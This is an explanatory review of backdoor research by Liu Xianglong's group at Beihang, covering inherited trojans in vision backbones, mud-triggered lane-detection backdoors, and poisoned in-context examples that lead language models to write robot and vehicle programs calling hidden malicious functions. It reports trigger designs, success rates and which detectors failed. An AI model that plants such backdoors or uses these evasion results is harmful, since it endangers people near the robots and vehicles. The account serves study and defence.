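# Backdoor and Trojan Attacks: The Research of Liu Xianglong's Group at Beihang University

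## What backdoors are and what the Beihang group studied

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in an AI system that stays hidden until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the system's input. The trigger may be a pattern in an image, an object in the street or a word in a request. Without the trigger, the system works as its users expect. Liu Xianglong, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, has published on such attacks with a group of colleagues since 2023. One of their two main studies examines backdoors that spread from an image model to the systems other people build on it. The other examines backdoors that spread from the examples in a language model's prompt to the robots and vehicles whose programs the model writes.

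### How a backdoor works

In *BadNets*, for example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to identify American road signs. Its accuracy was less than 1% below that of a normal network, but when a stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign. Anyone who tested the network on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

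Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means placing manipulated items in the data from which a model learns. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants. The share of images altered is called the poisoning rate. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network gives correct answers for ordinary images and the attacker's answer for images with the trigger.

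*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first of the Beihang papers, expresses this in notation. The trained network *f* gives an ordinary image *x* its correct label *y*, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. The same image with the trigger *T* added is written φ(*x*, *T*), and the network gives it the label *ŷ* that the attacker chose, so *f*(φ(*x*, *T*)) = *ŷ*. In the simplest case, *ŷ* is the same for every image.

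To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues describe two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only detects the sticker, and a final layer overrides the first whenever the second detects one. An attacker who delivers a network to a customer cannot add the second network, because the customer has already fixed the design. Instead, the attacker trains the permitted network on poisoned data so that its weights do both jobs.

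### How backdoors differ from other attacks

An adversarial example is an altered input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Other researchers had already made stickers that caused such a model to misclassify stop signs, but the stickers needed patterns that exploited that network's own mistakes. An attacker who first plants a backdoor in the network can choose any sticker, including one that drivers would ignore. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because people build networks to recognise properties of inputs and respond to them, and a backdoored network does the same with its trigger.

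A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The person who writes the prompt knows its purpose and uses the model without changing it. An attacker has to prepare a backdoor beforehand, and the person who triggers it may be an ordinary user making an ordinary request.

Ordinary malicious software consists of instructions that an analyst can read and a scanner can search for. A backdoor in a neural network is stored in the same weights that do the legitimate work, and nobody can tell what each weight is for by reading them. The distinction between malicious software and backdoors is less sharp in the Beihang group's work on language models, where the end product of the attack is a defective program.

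### The model supply chain

The concern about suppliers also begins with *BadNets*, which is subtitled "Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain". Training a large network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, and few people owned the necessary machines, so many rented them. Two days before the deadline of that year's main machine-learning conference, the hourly price of one of Amazon's 16-processor machines reached its permitted maximum of $144. Others handed the whole training job to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished model, and in either case somebody else controlled the weights.

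Gu and colleagues modelled the first arrangement as a deal between a customer and a trainer. The customer specifies the design, keeps a private set of test images and accepts the trained network only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold *a\**. A dishonest trainer must pass this test without seeing the images, and must also make the network answer differently from an honestly trained one whenever the trigger is present. The customer does not test for a trigger, so the two aims do not conflict. Earlier poisoning attacks were cruder. In one that Gu and colleagues cite, an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make a network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, but a routine accuracy check would have exposed the damage.

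The downloaded model matters more for the Beihang work. Pre-training is the initial training of a model on a large dataset, after which others can reuse it. The reused part of a pre-trained vision model is the backbone, which turns an image into features, a numerical description of its contents. A developer adds a new component and trains it on a smaller dataset for a particular job, called the downstream task, such as locating objects. This further training is fine-tuning, and it may change the backbone as well or only the added component. If *f* is the backbone and *g* the added component, the finished system computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) for an image *x*. The developer of *g* therefore depends on the output of *f*, including any distortion a trigger causes.

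Gu and colleagues also tested this by retraining their backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, reducing accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture. They also looked at how people obtained pre-trained models and found that the usual methods would often let an attacker substitute a backdoored copy. But American and Swedish signs are similar, and both tasks were classification. Six years later, Liu and colleagues set out to test whether a backdoor can survive a move to a different kind of task.

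Language models gave attackers a second route, because users can adapt them without training. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, without changing its weights. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a household robot. A demonstration pairs the instruction to microwave some bread with a short program that makes the robot go to the kitchen, find the microwave, put the bread in and switch the microwave on. Given a new instruction, such as to pick up a delivery in the hallway, the model writes a program that follows the same pattern. A robot or vehicle that acts by running such programs is called a code-driven embodied agent. Whoever supplies the demonstrations has some influence over what the agent does, and the paper's "contextual backdoors" come from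 poisoning a few of them. The agent's supply chain therefore includes prompts and generated code as well as data and models.

A successful backdoor reliably produces the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and leaves the system behaving normally otherwise, so researchers measure both. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the planted behaviour occurs. A high rate alone proves little, since a broken classifier that called every sign a speed-limit sign would score 100%. For image models, researchers usually measure normal behaviour by accuracy on clean images. For language models that write programs, Liu and colleagues require the programs to be free of planted defects whenever the trigger word is absent. They measure failures by the false activation rate, which is the share of trials without the trigger word in which the model still writes a backdoored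 program.

### The group and its papers

Liu Xianglong publishes in English as Xianglong Liu. As of November 2025, dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 84 journal articles and 144 conference papers by Liu. Only a handful are about backdoors. Far more are about compressing neural networks to run on modest hardware, and many others are about adversarial examples.

Aishan Liu, the first author of both central backdoor papers, completed a doctorate at Beihang in 2021 under Liu Xianglong and Wei Li, then became an associate professor there. Aishan Liu lists backdoor attacks, adversarial examples and fairness testing among their research interests. Siyuan Liang of the National University of Singapore, Dacheng Tao and Jiakai Wang co-wrote both central papers, and Liang also co-wrote the lane-detection study. Tao supervised Aishan Liu during a visit to the University of Sydney and later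 worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Wang was at Beihang for the first paper and at Zhongguancun Laboratory for the second. Aishan Liu's *Selected Publications* also includes a 2025 Chinese textbook, *Introduction to AI Security*, written with Liu Xianglong, Wang, Tao and two others.

Because so many teams overlap, "the group's work" here means papers with Liu Xianglong as an author. He is the corresponding author of the two central papers. The pre-trained trojan paper came out in December 2023 and appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. The contextual backdoor paper came out in August 2024 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025 under a slightly different title, with "LLM Driven Embodied Agents" in place of "Embodied Agents".

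*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), appeared between these two, in May 2024. It is about attacks on the software that finds road markings for driver-assistance systems. Aishan Liu is its corresponding author, and the ACM Multimedia conference published it that year. Three more papers followed in December 2024. BDefects4NN, a database of backdoored networks for testing tools that try to locate the fault, appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. "Red Pill and Blue Pill" uses a backdoor to protect the privacy of web users. dblp also lists *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, by Jiakai Wang, Liu Xianglong and six others.

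The group does not seem to have published any new backdoor papers in 2026. Beihang University's profile of Liu Xianglong lists works from that year on traffic scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles and attacks on image generators, but none on backdoors. The most recent backdoor papers among Liu's selected publications date from 2025.

Two papers are easy to credit to the group by mistake because Aishan Liu co-wrote them. According to dblp, Liu Xianglong is not an author of either. BadCLIP, which Siyuan Liang, Mingli Zhu, Aishan Liu and three others presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024, attacks models that learn from paired images and text. VL-Trojan, whose first author is Jiawei Liang, appeared in February 2024, with a journal version in 2025. It attacks models that take images and instructions and produce text.

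### "Red Pill and Blue Pill": a backdoor that protects privacy

Tor is a network that hides which websites a person visits by relaying encrypted traffic through several computers. An eavesdropper near the user cannot read the traffic but can record its timing and direction, and can train a classifier to recognise individual pages from these patterns, which is called website fingerprinting. *TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled "Red Pill and Blue Pill") uses a backdoor to defend against this attack. The last relay inserts bursts of dummy data into the traffic of one chosen page. The eavesdropper records that traffic, labels it correctly and trains on it, so the classifier learns to associate the bursts with that page. The relay can then add similar bursts to the traffic of other pages, and the classifier mistakes them for the chosen page. If the eavesdropper has not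 retrained the classifier, the bursts act as an adversarial perturbation instead, with a weaker effect.

In a simulation with 95 monitored websites, the defence cut the accuracy of one leading attack from 99% to about 6% but added dummy data equal to 74% of the real traffic. A lighter version added only 15% and cut the attack's accuracy to about 17%. Liang and colleagues also tested a prototype on the live Tor network, where the same attack's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. Pages took 1.2% longer to load, but there was slightly more dummy data than real data. The most effective countermeasure they tested was fine-tuning on a small amount of clean traffic, which raised the accuracy of three attacks to between 21% and 29%. A redesigned trigger kept it below 10%. Liu Xianglong was an author of the December 2024 version but is not listed on the 2026 version.

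## Backdoors inherited from pre-trained vision models

An inherited backdoor is one that an attacker plants in a backbone *f* and that still works in the finished system *g*(*f*(*x*)), even though someone else later trains *g* on other data for another task. The attacker never sees *g*. Liu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor planted in a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, could survive in an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. They asked the same about instance segmentation, which also marks each object's pixels.

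Ordinary backdoors mostly stop working when an image classifier's backbone is reused in an object detector. Liu and colleagues planted seven existing kinds of backdoor in classifiers and then built detectors on the backbones. The simplest kind, a fixed patch like the sticker in *BadNets*, worked on 99.99% of images in the classifier when the poisoning rate was 10%, but on 0.03% in the detector. The most effective of the seven reached 9.37% in the detector.

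### Why the move to detection breaks a backdoor

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that different tasks use different features. Training a classifier gives the trigger a meaning that suits classification. When a developer later trains a detector on the same backbone, using that meaning doesn't help the detector fit the clean training data. The trigger still alters the backbone's output, but the detector has learned to rely on other features.

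The other explanation is that the classifier learned only a weak link between the trigger alone and the attacker's label. Attackers usually add the trigger to ordinary photographs, so the network associates the label with the trigger and its surroundings together. That is enough for the attack to work on a classifier, which labels the whole image, but a detector has to label what is inside one small box, so the attack depends more on the trigger alone.

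To make the trigger meaningful across tasks, Liu and colleagues gave it the texture of the class they wanted the system to report. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the colours and textures of others and can, for instance, give a cartoon character the surface of a banana. Earlier research had found that image networks rely heavily on texture and can recognise objects even in pictures that have been cut up and shuffled. The early layers of a backbone detect such textures whatever the later task, so a detector is likely to use them too.

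To strengthen the link between trigger and label, they trained the classifier on images of the trigger against a blank background. With nothing else in the picture, the network could only associate the label with the trigger.

### A false banana

In the main experiment, the attacker wants a detector to report bananas that are not there. Liu and colleagues added 1,300 trigger images labelled "banana" to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs commonly used for pre-training, and trained a standard network on the resulting dataset. On clean images, the network was almost as accurate as one trained without the trigger images, classifying 76.93% correctly compared with 77.70%.

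They next kept the backbone fixed, added a detector and trained only the detector on clean images, as an unsuspecting developer would. To test the system, they placed the trigger at random positions in ordinary pictures, where it covered about 3.5% of the image. The detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it "banana" in 88.20% of trials, averaged over five runs.

The attack's success depended mostly on the blank background. When Liu and colleagues put the same textured trigger on ordinary photographs during training, the success rate in detection was only 20.35%. The shade of the blank background also mattered, with grey giving 66.21% and black 70.21%. The choice of cartoon mattered less, with success rates above 79% for all four they tried. A trigger with a quarter of the area worked 42.10% of the time.

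The poisoning rate was 0.1%. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, this is about as many images as an average class contains, so the network was trained on roughly one trigger image for every real banana image. The poisoned images were also conspicuous, since each showed a strange object on an empty background. An automatic accuracy check would miss them, but a person looking through the banana folder would probably notice them. The attack depends on nobody inspecting the images, which is plausible for a dataset of this size and more plausible still for a developer who receives only the finished model.

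### Results on other tasks and models

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with four target classes: banana, umbrella, orange and zebra. They also tried it on a backbone pre-trained without labels, on two larger vision models, ViTAEv2-B and ViTAEv2-H, and on two systems that locate cars in three dimensions from a vehicle's camera. The table compares the attack's success with each system's ordinary performance, measured by average precision, a score that rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes. For the two driving systems, this score is for the easiest category of objects.

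| System built on the backbone | Attack success rate | Clean model shown the trigger | Average precision, clean model | Average precision, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet detection | 88.20% | not given | 54.76 | 53.72 |
| COCO detection, four classes | 86.64–99.00% | not given | 49.38 | 49.45–49.77 |
| COCO segmentation, four classes | 88.90–99.60% | not given | 52.81 | 50.85–51.18 |
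| COCO detection, backbone pre-trained without labels | 37.60% | not given | 46.63 | 51.23 |
| COCO detection, ViTAEv2-B | 52.90% | 0.70% | 54.60 | 50.10 |
| COCO detection, ViTAEv2-H | 55.60% | not given | not given | 52.70 |
| Driving, SMOKE detector | 11.86% | 0.00% | 15.56 | 12.93 |
| Driving, ImVoxelNet detector | 10.40% | 0.00% | 24.10 | 19.10 |

The COCO results are the strongest. The backdoor survived changes in both dataset and task, and the backdoored detectors performed at least as well on clean images as the clean detector did. None of the seven older attacks exceeded 6.90% on COCO detection.

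The attack succeeded much less often on the backbone pre-trained without labels. It learns to give similar features to different versions of the same image, so an attacker has no "banana" label to attach to the trigger. Liu and colleagues instead took a finished backbone released by Google and trained it further until its features for the trigger resembled its features for real bananas. This gives the attacker more control than poisoning a dataset, because the attacker can change the model's weights directly.

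They attacked the larger vision models in a similar way, by fine-tuning clean copies on a small poisoned dataset, because training such models from scratch was too expensive. In this scenario, the attacker publishes the altered copy on a page that resembles the original's. The alteration was less well hidden, however, because ViTAEv2-B lost about four percentage points of classification accuracy and 4.5 points of average precision in detection. A developer who compared the copy's scores with those published for the original might well notice.

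The driving results are weaker still. The trigger produced a false car in roughly one trial in nine, and average precision on easy objects fell by about a sixth for one system and a fifth for the other. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of "real-world attack potential", and their illustrations show the trigger on walls and road signs, but they did not drive a vehicle in the study. An occasional phantom car could matter to a moving vehicle, but the backdoor is unreliable and makes the detector noticeably worse.

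All of the attacks also add objects to a scene. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an inherited backdoor could make a real pedestrian or car disappear, which may be the more dangerous failure for a vehicle. The method does not obviously extend to disappearances, because the trigger works by resembling the object the detector is supposed to report.

These figures come from the 2023 version of the paper. Liu and colleagues kept the same abstract, which contains no success rates, for the June 2025 journal version and added a link to their code.

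### Could the trigger fool a clean model?

Any detector might classify a picture covered in banana texture as a banana. The trigger would then be an adversarial example, and avoiding suspicious downloads would not protect against it. The obvious control is to test the same trigger on a detector built on a clean backbone.

As the table shows, Liu and colleagues report this control only for ViTAEv2-B and the two driving systems, where false detections were reassuringly rare, at 0.70% and 0.00% of trials. They left the clean model's entry blank in the main ImageNet and COCO comparisons and in the experiment without labels.

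The detector behind the 20.35% result had a backbone trained on the same textured trigger and label, and only the background of the poisoned images differed. Poisoning is unlikely to have made that detector less responsive to the trigger, so a clean detector would probably have reported a banana in no more than about a fifth of trials. Texture alone could then explain some of the 88.20%, but not most of it. Success also fell to 23.91% when Liu and colleagues gave texture much more weight in designing the trigger, which counts against the texture explanation. They suspect that the trigger had become too similar to the real object for the network to learn it as something separate.

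However, the paper lists a 100% attack success rate in classification for the clean ViTAEv2-B, the same as for the backdoored version. If that is correct, the clean classifier also classified every image containing the trigger as a banana, and only the detection result depends on the backdoor. The entry may be a mistake, as the paper does not comment on it. A clean control in the main experiments would have settled this with little extra work.

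### Fine-tuning and detection

In the main experiments, the developer trained only the added component. Many developers also fine-tune the backbone, and doing so weakened the backdoor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the last one, two or three of the backbone's five stages on clean images, using the ImageNet detector with the 88.20% success rate. After six passes through the data, the success rate had fallen below 20% and the detector's ordinary performance had improved. They suggest that the backdoor shares many neurons with normal recognition, so training that improves recognition disrupts the backdoor.

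The backdoor's remaining effect was still stronger than that of the older attacks against a fixed backbone. According to the paper's ethics statement, developers can remove the backdoor by fully fine-tuning the backbone. The defence test does not quite establish this, because it always left the backbone's first two stages unchanged. Those stages handle simple features such as texture, which this trigger relies on.

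Liu and colleagues also tested three detection methods on the attack and, for comparison, on a *BadNets* backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that would make the model assign images to that class, and it flags the model if one class stands out. AEVA looks for a similar anomaly using only the model's answers to queries. TeCo examines incoming images instead of the model. It degrades each image in various ways, for example with blur or noise, and checks whether the label changes at a similar level of damage for each type of degradation.

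| Test | Clean model | *BadNets* backdoor | Inherited backdoor | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1.638 | 2.152 | 1.927 | above 2 means backdoored |
| AEVA | −0.651 | 4.568 | −0.653 | above 4 means backdoored |
| TeCo | not applicable | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |

Neural Cleanse and AEVA detected the *BadNets* model but missed the new one. AEVA gave the new model almost exactly the same score as the clean one. Neural Cleanse scored it about midway between the clean model and *BadNets*, just below the detection threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. TeCo still separated triggered images from clean ones fairly well. All three tests were on the original classifier. TeCo does not work on object detectors, so a developer could not use it to protect the finished system.

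### Earlier trojans in pre-trained models

Liu and colleagues describe their paper as the first to give pre-trained vision models backdoors that work on different downstream tasks. Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack by Yao and colleagues, had already altered a "teacher" classifier so that "student" classifiers adapted from it would inherit the backdoor.

*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) went further by letting the attacker choose a target even after the victim had put the system to use. Ji and colleagues altered a network trained on ImageNet and reused it to classify five kinds of flower. A second network could turn a picture of any desired object into a trigger. The trigger succeeded in 38.15% of trials, against 3.14% for a clean model. The main Beihang tables lack this clean-model control. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned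 the whole network at the setting that gave the best accuracy, the trigger still succeeded in between 17% and 29% of trials, similar to the success rate that remained in the Beihang test.

By comparison, the attacker in the Beihang research has to choose a class before pre-training, and the trigger is useful only if the developer's detector later has that class among its labels. For example, a backdoor built for the class "banana" has no effect in a tumour detector.

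*BadEncoder* (2021), by Jia, Liu and Gong, attacked backbones pre-trained without labels. One altered backbone passed its backdoor to several classifiers at once, and the attack also worked on CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. When Liu Xianglong's group repeated the attack and added an object detector, the attack had a success rate of 0.40%, compared with 37.60% for the group's own method.

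All three earlier attacks target classification tasks. The nearest exception is a model-reuse attack from 2018 that also affected systems predicting a number instead of a class. According to Liu and colleagues, it could make such systems give wrong answers but could not choose which ones. Their claim to be first therefore holds in a narrower form. Their attack seems to be the first to carry a chosen false answer from a pre-trained classifier into object detection and segmentation. In the main experiments it needed only poisoned data, whereas the earlier attackers usually needed control of the training.

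### Backdoors on the road

In the group's lane-detection study, the model keeps the same task after the attacker poisons its training data, but the trigger has to work when seen from a moving vehicle, at varying distances and angles and in different weather. An earlier attack, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), by Han, Xu and colleagues, used traffic cones in a fixed arrangement. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on one lane detector, it succeeded 94.18% of the time with the cones in their expected place, but 55.30% when they moved the cones and 51.36% in strong sunlight.

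BadLANE, the attack Zhang and colleagues developed, uses a trigger with no fixed shape, modelled on mud. The brown specks vary in position and outline during training, so the network learns to respond to their colour and quantity. A splash of mud on the road or dirt on the camera lens can then set off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second network to produce triggers that include the effects of sun, shadow, rain and snow, so that the attack would work in changing weather.

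They tested it on four lane detectors with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the main version of the attack, the trigger shifts every detected lane sideways, and the success rate is the share of lane points that appear where the attacker wants them. Averaged over nine conditions, this rate ranged from 83.35% to 95.16%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two points for one detector and by less than one for the others. With 1% poisoning, the success rate was between 66.82% and 88.20%. Removing the shapeless trigger weakened the attack mainly when the viewpoint changed, and removing the weather training weakened it mainly when the light or weather changed, as the design would predict.

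The success rates are hard to interpret on their own, because the measure seems to give about 50% to an attack that does nothing. On one detector, a simple white patch scored between 52.60% and 53% in every condition, including the one it was designed for. Results are easier to compare for the version of the attack that makes all lanes disappear, where BadLANE's average success was between 91.44% and 96.87% and no older method exceeded 55%. The comparison is nearly useless for the version that straightens curved lanes, where every method scored between 86% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues note that a straightened lane mostly overlaps the real one.

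They also put a backdoored detector in a small robot vehicle and drove it along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. They counted a trial as a success if the vehicle left its lane.

| Condition | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera level, normal light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Camera level, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

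Each figure comes from 20 runs. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but all 180 runs used the backdoored model. Other researchers had already shown that dirt patterns on a road can mislead a clean lane detector, and Zhang and colleagues cite that work as an inspiration. The test did not include a clean model driving past the same mud stickers, so it cannot separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the stickers themselves.

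Fine-tuning weakened this backdoor less than the inherited one. After 50 passes through clean data, the attack's success rate had dropped by only 7.41%. Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which deletes neurons from the network. When they removed 125 of the 512 neurons in one layer, accuracy on clean images fell to 30.10%, but the attack still succeeded 62.44% of the time.

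## Backdoors planted through a language model's examples

In a contextual backdoor attack, the attacker poisons some of the demonstrations in a language model's prompt, and the model learns in context to write programs that contain a hidden defect. The attacker doesn't have to change the model's weights, which is necessary to plant a backdoor in a vision model. Liu and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2024 paper on code-driven embodied agents. They tested it on simulated household robots and robot arms, on a system that edits images and answers questions about them, and on real vehicles.

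### From example to action

A poisoned demonstration looks much like a clean one, but its program also calls a function that the attacker wrote. The function has a harmless name and a plausible description, and the attacker has already installed it on the robot, for instance in a routine software update. When a user gives a similar instruction, the language model writes a program that contains the same call. When the robot runs the program, the function executes harmful code that the user cannot see. In the paper's driving example, a function that supposedly slows the car also checks the camera for a dog. If there is one, the car turns towards it and speeds up.

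The attack does damage only when the user's instruction contains a trigger word, such as "slowly" for a vehicle or "put" for a household robot, and the trigger object is in view when the program runs. Without the trigger word, the model should write a clean program, and if the object is not in view, the function behaves as its name suggests.

People use the trigger words in ordinary speech, so a user can meet the first condition without knowing it. The poisoned examples contained a small group of words with similar meanings, but in tests on a small robot vehicle the model also responded to words outside that group. Two synonyms that were not in the examples worked 75% and 85% of the time, and misspellings of "slowly" worked 83% of the time on average.

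The hidden code checks whether the agent's vision system has recognised a certain kind of object, so any object of that kind can serve as the trigger, with no special texture or pattern needed. When Liu and colleagues chose "kite" as the trigger and tried five different pictures of kites, the attack succeeded 86.9% of the time.

They studied five kinds of harm: making the agent carry out malicious actions, slowing it down, shutting it down, making it produce racially biased images, and sending private images to the attacker. Most of the experiments tested malicious actions. The other four attacks succeeded in 80% to 90% of trials, though the result for biased images comes from only ten samples.

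### Results in simulation

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with eight demonstrations in the prompt. In the household test, the infected robot threw away a mobile phone it saw on a coffee table. In the manipulation test, a robot arm handled the wrong object. In the visual reasoning tests, the system gave a false answer or edited the wrong part of a picture. Liu and colleagues also adapted three earlier methods to the same tasks for comparison.

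| Task | Attack success rate | Best earlier method | False activation rate | Normal performance, clean prompt | Normal performance, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household planning | 82.5% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Robot manipulation | 83.3% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Reasoning about pairs of images | 90.5% | 67.2% | 9.5% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Questions about images | 86.6% | 70.1% | 7.1% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
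| Image editing | 87.0% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
| Tagging objects in images | 92.5% | 68.3% | 9.4% | 77.6% | 76.8% |

The attack did little harm to normal performance, although the household robot already performed poorly, completing only 18% of its tasks with a clean prompt. The planted behaviour was far more reliable than the robot's ordinary work.

A false activation causes no accident unless the trigger object is also in view, but it increases the attacker's risk of exposure. At these rates, a developer testing instructions without trigger words would find the unexplained function in between one in fifteen and one in nine programs. The earlier methods were often much easier to notice. The one that reached 66.7% in robot manipulation also had a false activation rate of 50%.

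The paper's abstract describes the attack as "poisoning just a few contextual demonstrations". The attack poisoned four of the eight examples in the prompt, a rate of 50%, compared with 0.1% in the false-banana attack on vision models. Lowering the poisoning rate reduced both the success rate and the false activation rate. Liu and colleagues used other language models to refine the wording of the examples. When they used randomly chosen examples instead, success on the image-pair task fell from 90.5% to 20.6%.

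They also tried the image-pair task on Davinci-002, another OpenAI model, and on an early version of Google's Gemini. Gemini had the highest success rate, 94.3%, but also a false activation rate of 19.0%. They suspected that Gemini was better at learning from examples and so applied the poisoned pattern too widely. All three models are long out of date, so the figures don't show how current models would behave.

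### Tests on vehicles

The first vehicle was a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, which Liu and colleagues drove on an indoor track. It had to follow a lane, avoid hitting a vehicle in front, and park. The trigger object was a picture of a dog in a helmet, placed outside the lanes. The car failed these tasks in 100%, 90% and 95% of runs with the picture present, compared with 20%, 25% and 25% without it. Each figure comes from 20 runs. Every instruction contained a trigger word, so the comparison shows the effect of the object alone.

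The second was a full-size test vehicle in an enclosed area. The driver's instruction was to go straight slowly and stop behind a box, and GPT-3.5-turbo turned this into commands for the vehicle. When a picture of the dog, no bigger than a sheet of A4 paper, was beside the route, the vehicle hit the cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs. Without the picture, it stopped in time in all 10. In the two runs where the attack failed, the camera had not recognised the dog because of its distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle issued a warning and began to brake, but only in the last half second.

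Ten runs per condition are enough to show that the effect is real, but not to measure it precisely. The vehicle was a beta version of a commercial system that Liu and colleagues had adapted so that a language model could control it. The result therefore applies to vehicles driven by generated programs, which ordinary driver-assistance systems do not use.

Even so, physical tests are uncommon in this field. A table of attack studies in the 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists the Beihang study as simulation with partial real-world tests, and several later backdoor studies as simulation alone.

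### Defences tested in the paper

Liu and colleagues tried to stop the attack at three points: the prompt, the program and the vehicle's behaviour. A filter that looks for suspicious words found only 2 of 20 poisoned prompts, probably because words such as "red" and "yellow" are normal in instructions about images. Adding eight clean examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%. They expected more clean examples to weaken the backdoor further, but the model's limit on prompt length prevented them from adding any. Current models accept much longer prompts, so this defence might now work better. With a tool that selects the most relevant examples for each request, the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time, because 42% of the selected examples were poisoned.

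Checking the programs was equally ineffective when the function's code was hidden. An automatic detector of malicious Python code identified one of 20 backdoored programs. Five developers with three to five years' experience examined 20 programs and found nothing suspicious. When they could also read the function's code, they identified 65% of the programs as defective, taking an average of 15.4 minutes per check. Liu and colleagues consider such access "often unpractical", but the result shows that the attack depends heavily on the function's code staying hidden.

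The most effective defence was a monitor that estimated driving risk and stopped the small vehicle when the risk was too high. It reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 25% in 20 tests, but also reduced normal performance by 10%. This kind of monitor can work without information about the source of the danger, but it can only prevent dangerous driving and would not detect, for example, a vehicle uploading pictures of passers-by.

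Liu and colleagues emailed their results to OpenAI and Google. Those companies could make their models more cautious with unfamiliar functions, but they do not control what software a robot's owner installs.

### Is the backdoor in the model?

Anyone who examined the weights of GPT-3.5-turbo after the Beihang attack would find nothing wrong with them, so in the narrow sense the model has no backdoor. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses "model-weight backdoor" only when the hidden behaviour is in the weights. Matsuoka accepts "contextual backdoor" for a concealed, lasting condition in a prompt or memory, provided that its location is clear. Ordinary malicious software is a separate category because it leaves different evidence and requires different remedies.

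A poisoned example in one conversation is gone when that conversation ends. According to Matsuoka, it becomes a lasting implant only if the system stores it and loads it again later. The Beihang attack could meet this condition if a developer used somebody else's collection of examples in every prompt. The paper suggests that an attacker could download a model, infect it through examples and publish the infected copy. But the published weights would not contain the examples, so the attacker would also have to persuade people to use a poisoned prompt.

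A more serious objection is that an attacker who can install code on a robot may not need a language model. In the test with biased images, for instance, the attacker altered a function that the image-editing system already used, so a model with a clean prompt would presumably have called it too. The obvious control would be to install the hidden function, give the model only clean examples and count how often it called the function. Liu and colleagues left the attack figures for the clean prompt blank in their main tables, so it is hard to say how much the poisoned examples added.

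However, the model determines when the malicious function is called. In household planning, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of trials with a trigger word, while only 7.5% of programs written without one contained the backdoor. No code on the robot checks for the word. The experiments show that the model learned the distinction from the poisoned examples and extended it to synonyms they did not contain. This makes the function harder to find, because it is absent from most of the programs a tester would see. The attack is best understood as a combination of malicious software, which causes the harm, and poisoned examples, which help conceal the software.

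### Later attacks on robots and agents

Other researchers have shown that an attacker who can train a language model can make it misdirect a robot without a hidden function. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) divides backdoors in robots into those planted through poisoned examples, through the model supply chain and during training, and places the Beihang attack in the first group. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that enter decision-making systems through fine-tuning. Their attacks, known as BALD, affected driving and household tasks on models including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, according to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026). Another attack, Robo-Troj, makes a robot's planner produce malicious plans when trigger words appear in the task. It poisons "soft prompts", strings of numbers trained to adapt a model in place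 of written instructions, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) ran the clearest test in *From Prompt to Physical Action*. They fine-tuned four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples, so that a trigger phrase in an instruction would make a robot car turn left regardless of the user's request. In their scenario, an attacker distributes the result as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a model. The attack worked in 83% of trials on average, in simulation and on a real car, and the models still handled more than 93% of ordinary instructions correctly.

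The attack failed when Xie and Wei-Kocsis poisoned only an earlier stage, in which the model describes the next movement in plain language. The trigger changed the description, but the model still wrote a command that matched the user's original instruction, and the car followed it. A backdoor therefore has to reach the output that the robot executes. The Beihang attack does so by placing the harmful call in the program.

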